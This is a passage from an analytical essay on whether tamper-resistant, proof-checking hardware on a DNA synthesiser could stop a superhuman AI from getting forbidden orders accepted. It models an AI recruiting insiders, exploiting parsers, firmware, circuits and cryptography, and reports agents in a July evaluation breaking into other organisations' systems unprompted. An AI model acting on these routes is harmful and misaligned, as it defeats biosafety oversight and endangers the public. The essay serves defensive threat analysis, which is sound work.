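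Aarne and Petrie rely more on rivalry. They would station a representative of each major bloc of states at every production site and have somebody other than the manufacturer test the chips. Changing the design would require authorisation from an international body. Chips would go to testing facilities at random, so that a bribed tester couldn't count on receiving the compromised ones. Inspectors would also examine about one finished device in 1,000 in great detail. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, the chance of examining at least one would be $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. For a single compromised device it would be only 0.1%, so these inspections would offer little protection against an attacker who needs only one synthesiser.

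Two rival blocs could also each supply a checking chip for a device that locks itself whenever the chips disagree. Bribing one bloc's engineers would then not be enough to get a forbidden order accepted, but it might shut the machine down. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the chips, so Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

This arrangement protects against states as long as the blocs don't collude. An AI belongs to neither bloc and could recruit one person on each side without either government knowing. It would still have to recruit both among people who are watching each other, so the factory is an unattractive place to start.

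A hospital has no foreign observers, and the authority's office probably has none either. Requiring a second authority to sign would help there, if that authority assessed the sequence itself. The AI would then have to get past two separate sets of tests, whereas two officials in the same office might read the same report.

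## Automated search for flaws in firmware, chip designs and cryptography

An AI that found a flaw it could exploit over a network would not need help from an official, a technician or anyone else. The upper-bound argument assumes that no such flaw would be enough to defeat the chip. AI systems have become very good at finding flaws in ordinary software, and in 2026 one also weakened a proposed signature scheme. It is less certain that they could defeat a small chip that only reads an order, a signature and a proof, because it has little in common with the programs they have broken so far.

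### Where a flaw could lie

On the synthesiser, a mistake in any of seven layers might let a forbidden order through.

| Layer | How people and AI systems look for flaws | Repair after sale |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Search for harmful orders that the rules allow | Easy if the chip accepts signed rule updates |
| Proof checker | Read the code and try to make it accept a contradiction | Possible if the code is in rewritable memory |
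| Code that reads the proof (the parser) | Feed it millions of malformed files and watch for crashes | Possible if the code is in rewritable memory |
| Boot firmware, which starts the chip | Read the code, or reconstruct it from the stored program | Impossible for any part in read-only memory |
| Circuit design | Simulate it, or use software to explore the states it can reach | Rare, though software can sometimes avoid the faulty part |
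| Manufactured chip | Compare its behaviour or layout with the design | Replacement only |
| Cryptography | Look for mathematical shortcuts and coding mistakes | Possible if the chip supports another scheme |

An AI could search for gaps in the specification without knowing anything about the chip. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that DNA companies' screening software failed to recognise many of them. A software update then caught most but not all of the redesigned proteins.

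Read-only memory protects code from an attacker who wants to change it, but any flaw in the code lasts as long as the chip. In 2019 a hacker published a flaw in the start-up code of iPhones from the 4S to the X, and Apple could not fix it in phones it had already sold. Exploiting that flaw requires a cable, so an AI couldn't do it over a network. But if the synthesiser's parser were in read-only memory and had a serious flaw, the AI could reach that flaw by submitting an order.

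Automated search can also find design flaws in finished chips. In 2024 researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, ran the same randomly generated programs on several makers' processors and looked for differences in the results. They found that one design let any program overwrite any part of the computer's memory. The only remedy was to switch off a large group of the processor's instructions. To use that flaw, an attacker would have to run a program on the processor, and a chip that treats proofs as data would not allow that.

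### What AI systems found in software in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it initially gave only to selected companies and open-source developers because of its skill at breaking software. To test it, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*) put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model to find a vulnerability. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. Another copy then judged whether each reported bug was real and important.

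In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash machines remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. With no help after the initial request, the model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, and wrote an attack that took complete control of a server over the internet. It turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, compared with twice in several hundred attempts for Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6.

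Two other results are closer to what an attacker would need against the synthesiser. The model could reconstruct plausible source code from a compiled program, and it used this to find firmware flaws that gave full control of smartphones. Keeping the chip's firmware secret would therefore add little protection once an attacker had a copy of the compiled program. The model also found mistakes in widely used cryptography libraries, including one that let an attacker bypass certificate authentication. A provable contract relies on a similar check to verify the authority's signature.

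The model found many flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a successful remote attack, because Linux has several layers of defence. Carlini and colleagues concluded that defences which work by making an attack tedious may become much weaker, while hard barriers remain useful. A checker that never executes anything in a proof has such a barrier.

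Outsiders could not verify most of these claims in April, because developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws. Professional reviewers examined 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. But *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, points out that the 89% figure doesn't measure how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable. Researchers have found that similar models report plausible but nonexistent flaws in patched code.

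False alarms waste a defender's time, but they would be less of a problem for someone attacking a proof checker. If the checker accepts a proof of a contradiction, the attacker knows at once that the flaw is real. An attacker with a copy of the checker could test millions of candidate proofs automatically, without consulting an expert or alerting the hospital.

Evidence from outside Anthropic supports the general picture. *TitanCA* (2026) describes a project by Singapore Management University and the government agency GovTech that found 203 confirmed, previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. The project used a series of language-model agents, each filtering out false alarms from the one before. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that by November agents had found, confirmed and patched flaws in real software without human intervention. It also recounts how OpenAI's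 agents, during an evaluation in July, turned to other organisations' systems without human direction. Over days to weeks, they found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities in those systems, which Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the evaluation group METR independently confirmed. This is strong evidence that an AI can remotely break into ordinary computers, such as those in a biosafety authority's office.

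### What the Apple M5 attack bypassed

In May 2026 Calif, a small security company, announced an attack that bypassed a hardware protection on computers with Apple's M5 chip. Apple had spent five years developing this protection, called Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE). The chip tags each block of memory and gives a matching tag to the pointer that a program uses to find the block. If the tags differ, the chip stops the access. This makes it much harder to exploit bugs that let a program read or write outside its own memory.

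The attack gained full administrator rights from an ordinary user account on macOS 26.4.1, even though MIE was switched on. Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge* later traced it to two bugs in the code that macOS uses to connect to network file servers. In one, the code accepted the label on a server's reply without checking it against the original request. In the other, it passed on a block of memory without checking how much of it the server had filled. Apple fixed both in macOS 26.6.

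The attack gave control of the operating system, which is different from extracting keys from the chip or replacing its start-up code. It did not require a flaw in the M5 itself, and the attacker already had to be able to run programs on the computer. MIE makes software bugs harder to exploit but doesn't remove them, and Calif acknowledged that Apple never meant it to be "hacker-proof".

Calif's staff found the bugs on 25 April and had a working attack by 1 May, which they later described as about five days' work. Mythos Preview assisted throughout, including in finding the bugs, but Calif credited human experts with the harder job of getting past MIE. Comparing Apple's five years with Calif's five days exaggerates the attackers' advantage, because Apple had to defend against every attack of this type, while Calif needed only one that worked and had already been studying similar protections.

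Both bugs were in code that reads data from a machine somebody else controls. A proof-checking chip's parser also reads such data, so for the chip, the location of the bugs matters more than the speed of the attack.

### Whether these results apply to a tiny checker

The programs in these tests are much larger than a 300-line checker, which a competent reviewer could read in an afternoon. Most of the bugs that Carlini and colleagues described were memory errors in programs written in C and C++. The checker's designers can avoid most such errors by using a memory-safe language, but they would have to keep its protections in place throughout. The model also found a memory error in software written in such a language, where the programmers had bypassed the protections to deal directly with hardware. A program that only compares symbols has little reason to do this, but the code that controls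 the pumps might.

Small kernels have still contained soundness bugs, which let a checker accept a false statement. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in a 2020 paper that people had found about one critical bug a year in the proof assistant Coq. Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda had soundness bugs too. But these programs implement much richer logics than Metamath. They must often work out whether two different expressions compute to the same thing, whereas a Metamath checker mainly substitutes symbols and compares the results. Their record is therefore a better guide to the risk of a complicated logic than to that of a 300-line checker. Proofs in a simple logic can be much longer, however, so the chip has more data to read and store.

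That makes the parser important. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. Earlier testing with millions of random files had missed it. The program counted the parts of each picture, and the count could grow too large for the table that recorded it. Ordinary videos never have enough parts for this to happen, but an attacker can make one that does. A proof with a huge number of steps might cause the same error in a carelessly written parser. Designers can reduce the risk by setting a maximum proof length and using a simple format with no compression or optional parts.

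### Searching circuit designs

Engineers usually describe a digital circuit in a language such as Verilog, and software turns the description into a layout. An AI can therefore search a circuit design for flaws much as it would search a program, as the agents in *Mjolnir* did for roots of trust. There is much less evidence that AI systems can do this well for circuits than for software. *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, from Arteris, which sells chip-design technology, notes that models have few open hardware designs to learn from. But the open designs include OpenTitan and Caliptra, which are both roots of trust, so an AI would have seen more examples of this kind of chip than the overall shortage suggests.

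Much of the research is about helping defenders. *SecureRAG-RTL* (2026) combines several language-model agents with retrieved reference material to detect vulnerabilities in circuit descriptions. *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs* (2026) also covers fixing them.

*Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs* (2026) includes a case study in which a formal tool helped a language model repair a bug in the design of a RISC-V processor. The researchers had inserted the bug themselves, and the language model failed to repair it unaided. They then used a model checker, a program that explores the states a circuit can reach and reports any that break a stated rule. Once the researchers gave the language model one of the broken rules, it found and repaired the bug without being told its location or type. The case study covers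 only this one artificial bug, so it doesn't show how often the method would work on real mistakes.

An attacker could use the same combination. When a model checker finds a broken rule, it also produces the series of inputs that breaks it, which a defender can use as a bug report. An attacker who can send those inputs to the chip may already have most of an attack.

### What defenders can do before manufacture

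The manufacturer can run these searches first, with full access to the source code and circuit design, and fix whatever they find. This helps most when the chip is simple. If a search has a 95% chance of finding each exploitable flaw, independently of the others, an operating system with 1,000 such flaws would be left with about 50. A checking chip with two would have a roughly 90% chance ($0.95^2$) of being left with none.

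Searching again with the same model may not help much, because it could miss the same flaw each time, but a later model might find it. *SoK* estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models on security tests by about eight months. A capability that only a few companies have when engineers finish the design could therefore be widely available before the chip has been in use for long. The manufacturer can search again with each new model, but can repair existing chips only if they accept updates. An update system also gives the AI another target, since anyone who can forge or approve an update can replace the checker.

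Finding a flaw also doesn't guarantee a prompt fix, as the thousands of unpatched flaws from April showed. AI can help with repairs too, and *SoK* reports that Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025. A small chip with one manufacturer should be easier to keep repaired than thousands of volunteer-run projects.

Defenders can use proofs to rule out entire types of error, which no search can do. If they prove that the parser never reads or writes outside its own memory on any input, no attacker, however intelligent, will find that type of error in the code. They can also prove the whole checker correct. Candle, a proof checker published in 2022, has a machine-checked proof that its machine code accepts only valid theorems. That proof assumes the processor behaves as specified, so it doesn't rule out errors in the circuits or physical faults.

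Someone also has to check that the theorem expresses what the designers meant. Anthropic's November 2026 cryptography results included proofs that Lean had checked, but Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that only AI models had compared the formal statements with the claims in the papers. If chip designers let an AI write both the specification and the proof, they could get a valid proof of the wrong property. The specification for a small checker should be short enough for several people to read and compare with what they want.

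### Finding weaknesses in cryptography

The synthesiser's chip would also fail if the AI could forge the biosafety authority's signature. With a good enough mathematical shortcut for breaking the signature scheme, the AI would need only the authority's public key, and every machine that relied on that key would accept the forged orders. Neither the enclosure nor the proof that the checker was correct would prevent this.

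Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported a weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme. HAWK was a candidate for a NIST standard that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that makes the secret key easier to recover. For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the expected work fell by a factor of about 67 million, from $2^{64}$ operations to $2^{38}$. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to restore the intended security.

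The researcher who directed the model was not an expert in this type of cryptography and mostly gave advice on organising the work. The HAWK team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the result, according to The Hacker News (2026). No deployed system was at risk, because HAWK was still a candidate.

The other main result in July concerned AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. The usual version scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers often study weakened versions with fewer rounds. Mythos Preview sped up the best known attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. But the attacker would still need $2^{105}$ chosen messages encrypted under the secret key, and encrypting them at a billion per second would take more than $10^{15}$ years. The attack also doesn't work on the full ten rounds.

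The AES work also showed that some results require a lot of human checking. The model's first answers were that improvement was impossible, and the researcher had to tell it to keep looking for new ideas. It then found the attack in about a week, but two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to verify because they could run it. An AI trying to forge signatures could also check its results easily, since anyone with the public key can test whether a forgery works.

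The November results were more relevant to the cryptography that a new chip might use. They concerned lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which underlie NIST's new signature standard ML-DSA. An internal Claude model found a way for quantum computers to solve very large versions of certain lattice problems faster than earlier methods could. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, calculated that using this method to attack even the smallest standard versions would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. Earlier attacks need far less computation and are still impractical. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system.

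CIRG nevertheless expected the quantum attack to improve. It also mentioned separate work, based on a result from OpenAI, in which ordinary computers attack some lattices in slightly less than exponential time. None of this would let an AI forge an order today, but it is a good reason not to rely on a single mathematical problem for the whole life of a chip. CIRG recommended combining schemes with different foundations. The synthesiser could require both a lattice signature and one based on hash functions, which produce short fingerprints of messages, so that an attacker would have to break both.

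CIRG also advised designers to make schemes quick to replace. That can be hard for specialised devices, as the security company Forescout warned in MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Also, if a proof-checking chip accepts updates signed only with the old scheme, an attacker who has broken that scheme can forge the update meant to replace it. The chip therefore has to include the second scheme from the start, and updates should need both signatures.

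CIRG also asked that AI companies publish which systems resisted their attacks and how much effort they had spent on each. This would provide some of the evidence about failed attacks that the record of broken chips lacks.

### Flaws that somebody planted

An attacker might exploit a flaw that somebody had planted deliberately instead of finding an accidental one. Researchers at the University of Michigan developed A2, the capacitor backdoor that Tegmark and Omohundro cited, and showed that someone at a chip factory could add its tiny analogue circuit to a finished layout. The capacitor's charge leaks away during normal use, so a program must make a chosen rare event happen many times in quick succession to gain full privileges. The researchers built a processor with the backdoor, and the ordinary test programs they ran did not trigger it.

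The added circuit does not appear in the Verilog description, so neither searching the description with an AI nor proving things about it would reveal the backdoor. On the synthesiser, the trigger could be an unusual pattern of steps in a submitted proof. The AI would then need only its normal right to submit orders, because an accomplice would have done the physical work years earlier. An AI might also discover a backdoor that a government had planted for its own use. A manufacturer that asks an AI to write or repair circuits gives it an opportunity to plant a backdoor itself, which is a good reason to have someone else check the result.

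The detailed inspections in the FlexHEG proposal could catch flaws inserted at the factory. If inspectors examine one chip in 1,000, they have about a 63% chance of examining at least one bad chip when there are 1,000 of them, but only about a 10% chance ($1-0.999^{100}$) when there are 100. To raise that 10% to 95%, they would need to examine about 3% of all production, which would be expensive if the examination destroys the chips.

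Inspectors must also recognise the flaw in the chips they examine. If they notice it in only one in ten of the bad chips they see, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 bad chips falls from 63% to about 10%. An added circuit as small as A2's could easily be that hard to spot among the millions of components on a modern chip.

A flaw in the masks, the templates used to print the circuits, would be in every chip made with them. Any sample of those chips would include the flaw, but inspectors who used the same method each time might miss it in every chip. They could find it by comparing a chip's layout with trusted design files, unless someone had altered those files too.

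## What can be proved about a physical device

Advocates of provable contracts have a strong reply to the record of broken chips: nobody had proved those chips secure. Proofs can rule out whole types of flaw in a parser, and perhaps in the enclosure too. But the enclosure would be harder to prove secure because it is made of metal, resin and a battery, whereas a parser is already close to a mathematical object.

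### What Tegmark and Omohundro asked for

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted the checking hardware to come with "proofs of detection of every physically possible attack". They imagined a device with many kinds of sensor and a precise contract for when it should warn the devices around it and when it should delete its secrets. They presented this as a problem researchers had yet to solve.

The same passage contains a more modest aim, a design provably safe against "specified levels of attack". For example, an engineer can specify an attack with a drill of a certain width and speed. But nobody has imagined every physically possible attack, so a proof covering all of them would have to start from the laws of physics instead of a list of tools. Tegmark and Omohundro accepted that an attacker with enough energy could destroy any device, but they wanted to ensure that no attacker could take control of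 one.

### Does a missing proof mean there is a way in?

The argument that safety requires proof relies on Gödel's completeness theorem. Let $A$ be the axioms that describe the synthesiser's chip and $S$ the statement that it is safe. A model of $A$ is anything that makes all the axioms true. By the theorem, any statement that is true in every model of $A$ can be proved from $A$, so if $S$ has no proof, it is false in at least one model.

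Tegmark and Omohundro concluded that there must then be a way to violate the safety property. This doesn't follow, because the model in which $S$ fails may not be the actual chip. Suppose the axioms include the rule that cutting any strand of the sensor mesh triggers erasure, but not the distance between strands. Nobody can then prove that a hole one millimetre wide triggers erasure, since a mesh with strands five millimetres apart also fits the axioms. If the real strands are 0.2 millimetres apart, the hole would cut at least one of them and trigger erasure. The proof is impossible only because the axioms omit the spacing, which the designers can measure and add.

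The argument does work for a finite machine whose axioms list every state and every change from one state to another. All models of such a list are the same apart from the names of the states, so if $S$ fails in one model, it fails in the machine itself. Tegmark and Omohundro pointed out that even the largest computers have a finite number of states. The argument therefore holds for the chip's digital logic, but a list of digital states leaves out voltages, temperatures and stray charges.

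A safety property that covers proofs of every possible length could be true but unprovable. Gödel's better-known incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent, usable set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements about whole numbers without a proof, and the safety property could be one of them. Designers can avoid this problem by setting a maximum proof length.

Even when $S$ has a proof, it is true of the actual chip, $D$, only if the axioms are too:

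$$A \vdash S \ \text{ and } \ D \models A \ \Rightarrow \ D \models S.$$

The first condition is that $S$ has a proof from $A$, which a proof checker can confirm. The second is that the chip satisfies the axioms, and people have to establish this by measuring and inspecting the chip. A chip with the A2 backdoor fails the second condition, because the hidden capacitor can change a stored bit that the digital description requires to stay the same.

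Tegmark and Omohundro recognised part of this problem. They asked researchers to find ways to bound the error in a digital description of a physical machine, and to design chips whose hidden flaws inspectors could reliably find.

### A theorem about a sensor mesh

A hypothetical theorem for the synthesiser's chip shows what such a proof would involve. Suppose the mesh consists of parallel conducting strips of width $w$, separated by gaps of width $g$, and someone makes a round hole of diameter $d$. In the worst case for the defender, the hole begins just inside the edge of one strip and leaves a sliver of it intact. To cut the next strip completely, the hole has to cover the rest of the first strip, the gap and the whole of the next strip. Any hole with

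$$d \ge 2w + g$$

therefore cuts at least one strip. If the strips are 0.1 millimetres wide and the gaps 0.2 millimetres, the limit is 0.4 millimetres.

The chip must also act before the tool reaches the keys. If the sensor reads the mesh every $t_s$ seconds, erasure takes $t_e$ seconds, and a tool moving at speed $v$ has to travel a distance $L$ from the mesh to the key memory, the chip wins the race when

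$$t_s + t_e < \frac{L}{v}.$$

If the device takes a reading every 10 milliseconds, erasure takes 20 milliseconds and a tool must travel 2 millimetres to reach the chip, the chip is safe from any tool slower than about 67 millimetres per second.

The theorem would then be that any round hole at least 0.4 millimetres wide makes the chip erase its keys within 30 milliseconds, and before a tool moving below that speed can reach them. The geometry is easy, but the theorem depends on several assumptions about the device and the attacker.

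| Assumption | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The battery supplies enough power until erasure is complete | The battery is old, or too cold to deliver its normal current |
| The temperature stays within the tested range | Some kinds of memory keep their contents for a while without power when they are very cold |
| The sensor reads the mesh on schedule | A firmware error or a faulty update delays the readings |
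| The tool is wide and slow enough | A finer tool fits through a gap, or a faster one reaches the memory first |
| A cut strip always changes the reading | Another conductor already joins the two sides of the cut |
| The mesh matches its drawing everywhere | The gaps are wider at a corner, a seam or the place where a cable enters |
| Nothing useful passes through an intact mesh | Radio emissions, heat, X-rays or the chip's ordinary inputs get through |

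A superhuman attacker with a laboratory would probably start by making a hole narrower than 0.4 millimetres, which the theorem doesn't cover. People can already make far smaller holes, and Tarnovsky worked on features less than a two-thousandth of that width. A finer mesh would lower the limit, but the designers would have to keep it below the width of any hole an attacker might be able to make during the chip's lifetime.

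An AI with only a network connection can't make a hole of any size, so most of the table doesn't apply to it. It would examine the last assumption, because its orders and proofs pass through the mesh by design. If the same processor reads the mesh and checks proofs, the AI might also look for a way to disturb the schedule of sensor readings. Against this attacker, a proof that the chip handles every possible input correctly would give more protection than the mesh theorem.

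An attacker who knows physics that people don't might defeat the chip through an assumption missing from the table. A machine-checked proof states every axiom it uses, but it can't guarantee that the words in those axioms match the device. One such word is "erased". In the formal model, a memory cell contains only a zero or a one. A real cell that has held the same value for years may retain a faint physical trace of it after it is erased, so an attacker could recover the key from the chip even if the theorem is true of the model.

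Sensors can weaken some of these assumptions. With a thermometer, the designers no longer have to assume that the chip stays warm, only that the thermometer is accurate and that the chip reacts before it gets too cold. These are still assumptions about physical objects, so Tegmark and Omohundro asked for provably valid sensors as well. They also suggested comparing several sensors that measure related things, since an attacker could deceive a single one.

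*Private Circuits II* (2006), by Yuval Ishai, Manoj Prabhakaran, Amit Sahai and David Wagner, proves a theorem of this general kind about circuits. It shows how to convert any circuit into a larger one that erases its memory when it detects serious tampering. The attacker can alter only a limited number of wires in each clock cycle, but the changes can last and accumulate without limit. The attacker learns nothing that they couldn't learn by using the original circuit normally. This guarantee would be valuable if the synthesiser's pumps obeyed only commands authenticated with the chip's key. But the theorem covers only changes to the ones and zeros on wires, and the designers would still need evidence that no real tool could alter more wires at once than it allows.

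### Defeating a sound type system with memory errors

A security guarantee based on a correct theorem can fail if the hardware breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* (Govindavajhala and Appel, 2003) describes an experimental attack on the Java virtual machine, the software that runs Java programs. The virtual machine accepts programs from strangers after checking their types, which are rules about what kind of data each part of memory may hold. Researchers had proved these rules sound, so a program that passed the check should never be able to treat an ordinary number as a memory address. A program that could do so would be able to change anything in the virtual machine's memory.

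The soundness proofs assume that the computer carries out its instructions correctly. Govindavajhala and Appel wrote a program that followed every rule and waited for a hardware error. It filled the memory with copies of a single address, arranged so that a change to almost any one bit of a copy would make it point to data of the wrong type. The program repeatedly compared the copies with the original, and once it found one that had changed, it could use the mismatch to take over the virtual machine.

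On IBM's virtual machine, a change in any of 26 of the 32 bits in each address was enough. The program held 422,066 records with 249 copies of the address in each, in a memory space of 467 megabytes. The fraction of single-bit errors it could exploit was therefore

$$\frac{422{,}066 \times 249 \times 26}{8 \times 467 \times 2^{20}} \approx 0.70.$$

Errors elsewhere in the computer's memory were less useful. In each of 3,032 trials on a smaller machine, the researchers flipped one random bit anywhere in physical memory. The program took control in 998 trials (33%), close to the 32% their formula had predicted. On Sun's virtual machine, it succeeded in 112 of 292 trials (38%). Some errors crashed the computer instead, but a version of the program that used only the safest errors had about a 94% chance of succeeding before a crash.

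Govindavajhala and Appel induced real errors by heating the memory chips to 100°C. An attacker without physical access could send the program and wait for a natural error, such as one caused by a cosmic ray. An earlier study had found that a random error in the code of ssh, a program for logging in to other computers, had about a 0.1% chance of compromising its security. Govindavajhala and Appel's figure measures something different, but it is much higher largely because they could choose the program that the error would hit.

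They noted that the same technique works against proof-carrying code. On the synthesiser, this would matter most if the AI could supply programs for the machine to run. A chip that treats proofs only as data is less vulnerable, though the AI still chooses much of what fills the chip's memory. Error-correcting memory would repair most single-bit errors, and designers could also have the chip check each proof twice. These measures make it safer to assume that the hardware runs faithfully, but they don't prove that it does.

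### What the seL4 proof assumes about hardware

The best-known proof about working systems software concerns seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart). Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code matched its specification. They assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware were correct.

The list has since become shorter. On some processors, an automatic tool now proves that the compiled program matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code. seL4's developers expect that further proofs could remove these assumptions too, but they think there will always be "some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world".

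The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, that it stays within its operating conditions and that nobody has tampered with it. A proof-checking chip running seL4 would therefore depend on its enclosure to prevent tampering. The proofs can't show that the enclosure works, because they assume that nobody has got inside.

The seL4 developers also acknowledge that one of their assumptions is false. Their proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape. But the model omits timing, for example, which is the kind of leak Roche used against the YubiKey, so the proof covers only the channels in the model.

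The proof is still useful, because people deciding whether to trust the kernel can now concentrate on a short list of assumptions instead of thousands of lines of code. An attacker can read the same list, but would have had to look for flaws in the hardware anyway.

Engineers can also prove some facts about hardware, at least about its digital design. In 2023, verification software took seven and a half hours to prove that a division circuit was correct. Engineers still test complete processors with many random inputs, because full proofs are too difficult. A chip that only checks proofs would be much simpler, so proving its whole digital design correct is a reasonable goal.

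### Whether known physics is enough

In 2024 Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, and Omohundro argued publicly about whether such proofs could cover the physical world. Dickson thought people could at best prove things about rough approximations of it, over short periods. He gave the example of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers had used formal methods to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but they had no proof that it would land safely. By one analysis he cited, software accounted for only about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions.

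Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete theory of ordinary matter. He relied on the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in everyday experience, at energies below about $10^{11}$ electronvolts. A chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts, so an attacker with drills, lasers or ion beams would be working far below that limit. If Carroll is right, even a superhuman attacker is unlikely to defeat the chip with a new fundamental force.

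One commenter objected that nobody can use the equations of the Standard Model to calculate the behaviour of most everyday materials. Engineers instead use separate approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and choose them partly by experiment. Another commenter, who had worked on computer simulations of molecules, answered that physicists usually know what each approximation leaves out and why the omitted part is small, but thought the first commenter was probably right about formal verification.

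A security proof can rely on an approximation only if the effects it leaves out stay small even when an attacker tries to make them large. Treating memory as a store of ones and zeros works well until someone reads the same row often enough to cause Rowhammer errors. Omohundro used this example and proposed building a formal electrical model of the effect, then generating programs that provably avoid the dangerous access patterns. This could work for Rowhammer, but only because researchers had already discovered the effect and knew to model it.

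He also pointed out that a proof needn't simulate every particle. A weight of mass $m$ on an ideal spring of stiffness $k$ has constant energy

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2,$$

so its distance $x$ from the centre can never exceed $\sqrt{2E/k}$, however long it moves. Nobody has to calculate its path to know this.

General laws give similar limits for the synthesiser's chip, but these may be too loose to help. Physics alone guarantees only that an attacker's tool can't move faster than light, which crosses the 2 millimetres between the mesh and the memory in about 7 trillionths of a second. The chip needs 30 milliseconds to erase its keys, so to prove anything useful, its designers have to assume that tools are much slower than light, which is an assumption about what attackers can build.

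Another commenter raised the problem of how detailed a model should be, using a ship's power supply as the example. A model of every atom would be impossible to analyse, but a circuit diagram leaves out the possibility that the power source fails. It would also leave out a failure of the battery in the sensor mesh. Omohundro replied that engineers can't generally prevent physical failures, but can bound the probability of failure and limit the damage.

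This is much more achievable than detecting every physically possible attack. However, a bound on accidental failures only partly addresses deliberate attacks. If tests show that one battery in 10,000 fails each year, that rate applies to batteries in conditions like those of the tests, and it may not hold if an attacker cools the device.

Omohundro acknowledged a similar risk in physics. Some standard derivations assume, for instance, that gas molecules move independently of one another before they collide. A formal model would have to include these assumptions as axioms, and an AI with fine enough control over matter might be able to violate them, though he thought this unlikely.

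Dickson argued that even with perfect axioms, the hospital would need to know that its machine was the one described in the proof. Checking this might require taking the machine apart, and giving inspectors that much access would create security risks.

### Which parts of the device are open to proof

In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, distinguished between the properties people want a system to have, its specification, its implementation and reality. A mistake can enter at each step from one to the next. He likes formal verification but thought some of its advocates claimed too much. In his view, proving a system safe in a model of the world only shifts the problem to showing that the model is accurate enough. He would rather put the effort into working out directly what could go wrong.

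He was especially critical of the idea that a DNA synthesiser should prove its products safe for humans, which he thought would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. This is a fair objection to Tegmark and Omohundro's original wording, which called for AI systems to make only biological designs that were provably safe for humans. It doesn't apply to a synthesiser that relies on a biosafety authority's signature, which Omohundro also suggested in 2024. Hatfield-Dodds's point about models does apply to the sensor mesh, but engineers can measure strips of metal far more thoroughly than anyone can model a human body.

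In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, FlexHEG designers Aarne and Petrie (2025) expected that experts could verify the guarantee processor's firmware, software and logical design, even if another country had produced them. They named seL4 among the open-source projects that might supply parts. But they considered physical defences "much less amenable to formal verification" and hardware security a less established science than cryptography. They also thought a deliberate weakness would be harder to spot in an enclosure than in a cipher.

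For the enclosure, Aarne and Petrie therefore relied on other kinds of evidence. Rival states might design it together and justify every choice to one another, and independent researchers would receive randomly chosen devices to attack. Such attacks test the actual device, including any features the designers forgot to model, but they can't rule out an unknown attack the way a proof rules out a memory error.

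By 2025 Omohundro was more cautious, writing that a device is much harder to secure when an adversary physically possesses it. He noted that large data centres have guards and fences. He recommended looking for schemes in which only some of the hardware has to be trustworthy. In a blockchain, for example, many computers check the same records, and an attacker who controls a few of them can't change the result. He still supported provable contracts, on either secure hardware or a blockchain.

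Thousands of computers on a blockchain could check the AI's proof for the synthesiser, so an attacker who opened one of them would gain very little. But the pumps are all in one room, and a component there has to confirm that the network has approved the order before they start. That component could be simpler than a proof checker, because it would only need to verify signatures. It would still need an enclosure, and anyone who got inside could start the pumps without the network's approval.

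## Whether tamper resistance gives security or only time

Nobody can prove that an enclosure will keep out every possible tool, but it may still delay an attacker long enough for someone to intervene. People who guard nuclear material, for example, assume that a determined intruder can eventually get through any wall, and they try to make sure that help arrives first.

### The delay condition

Slides from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, state the rule they use: detecting an intrusion and responding to it must take less time than the intruder needs to finish. If an attack takes time $T$, the defenders notice it after time $D$ and their response takes time $R$, the barrier protects when

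$$D + R < T.$$

A stronger enclosure increases $T$, but this helps only if someone notices the attack. $T$ includes only the work done on the guarded machine, because an attacker can practise for two years on another synthesiser without setting off any alarm at the hospital. For Tarnovsky's attack, the relevant figure is therefore the six or seven hours he needed for each further chip, not the six months he spent developing the method.

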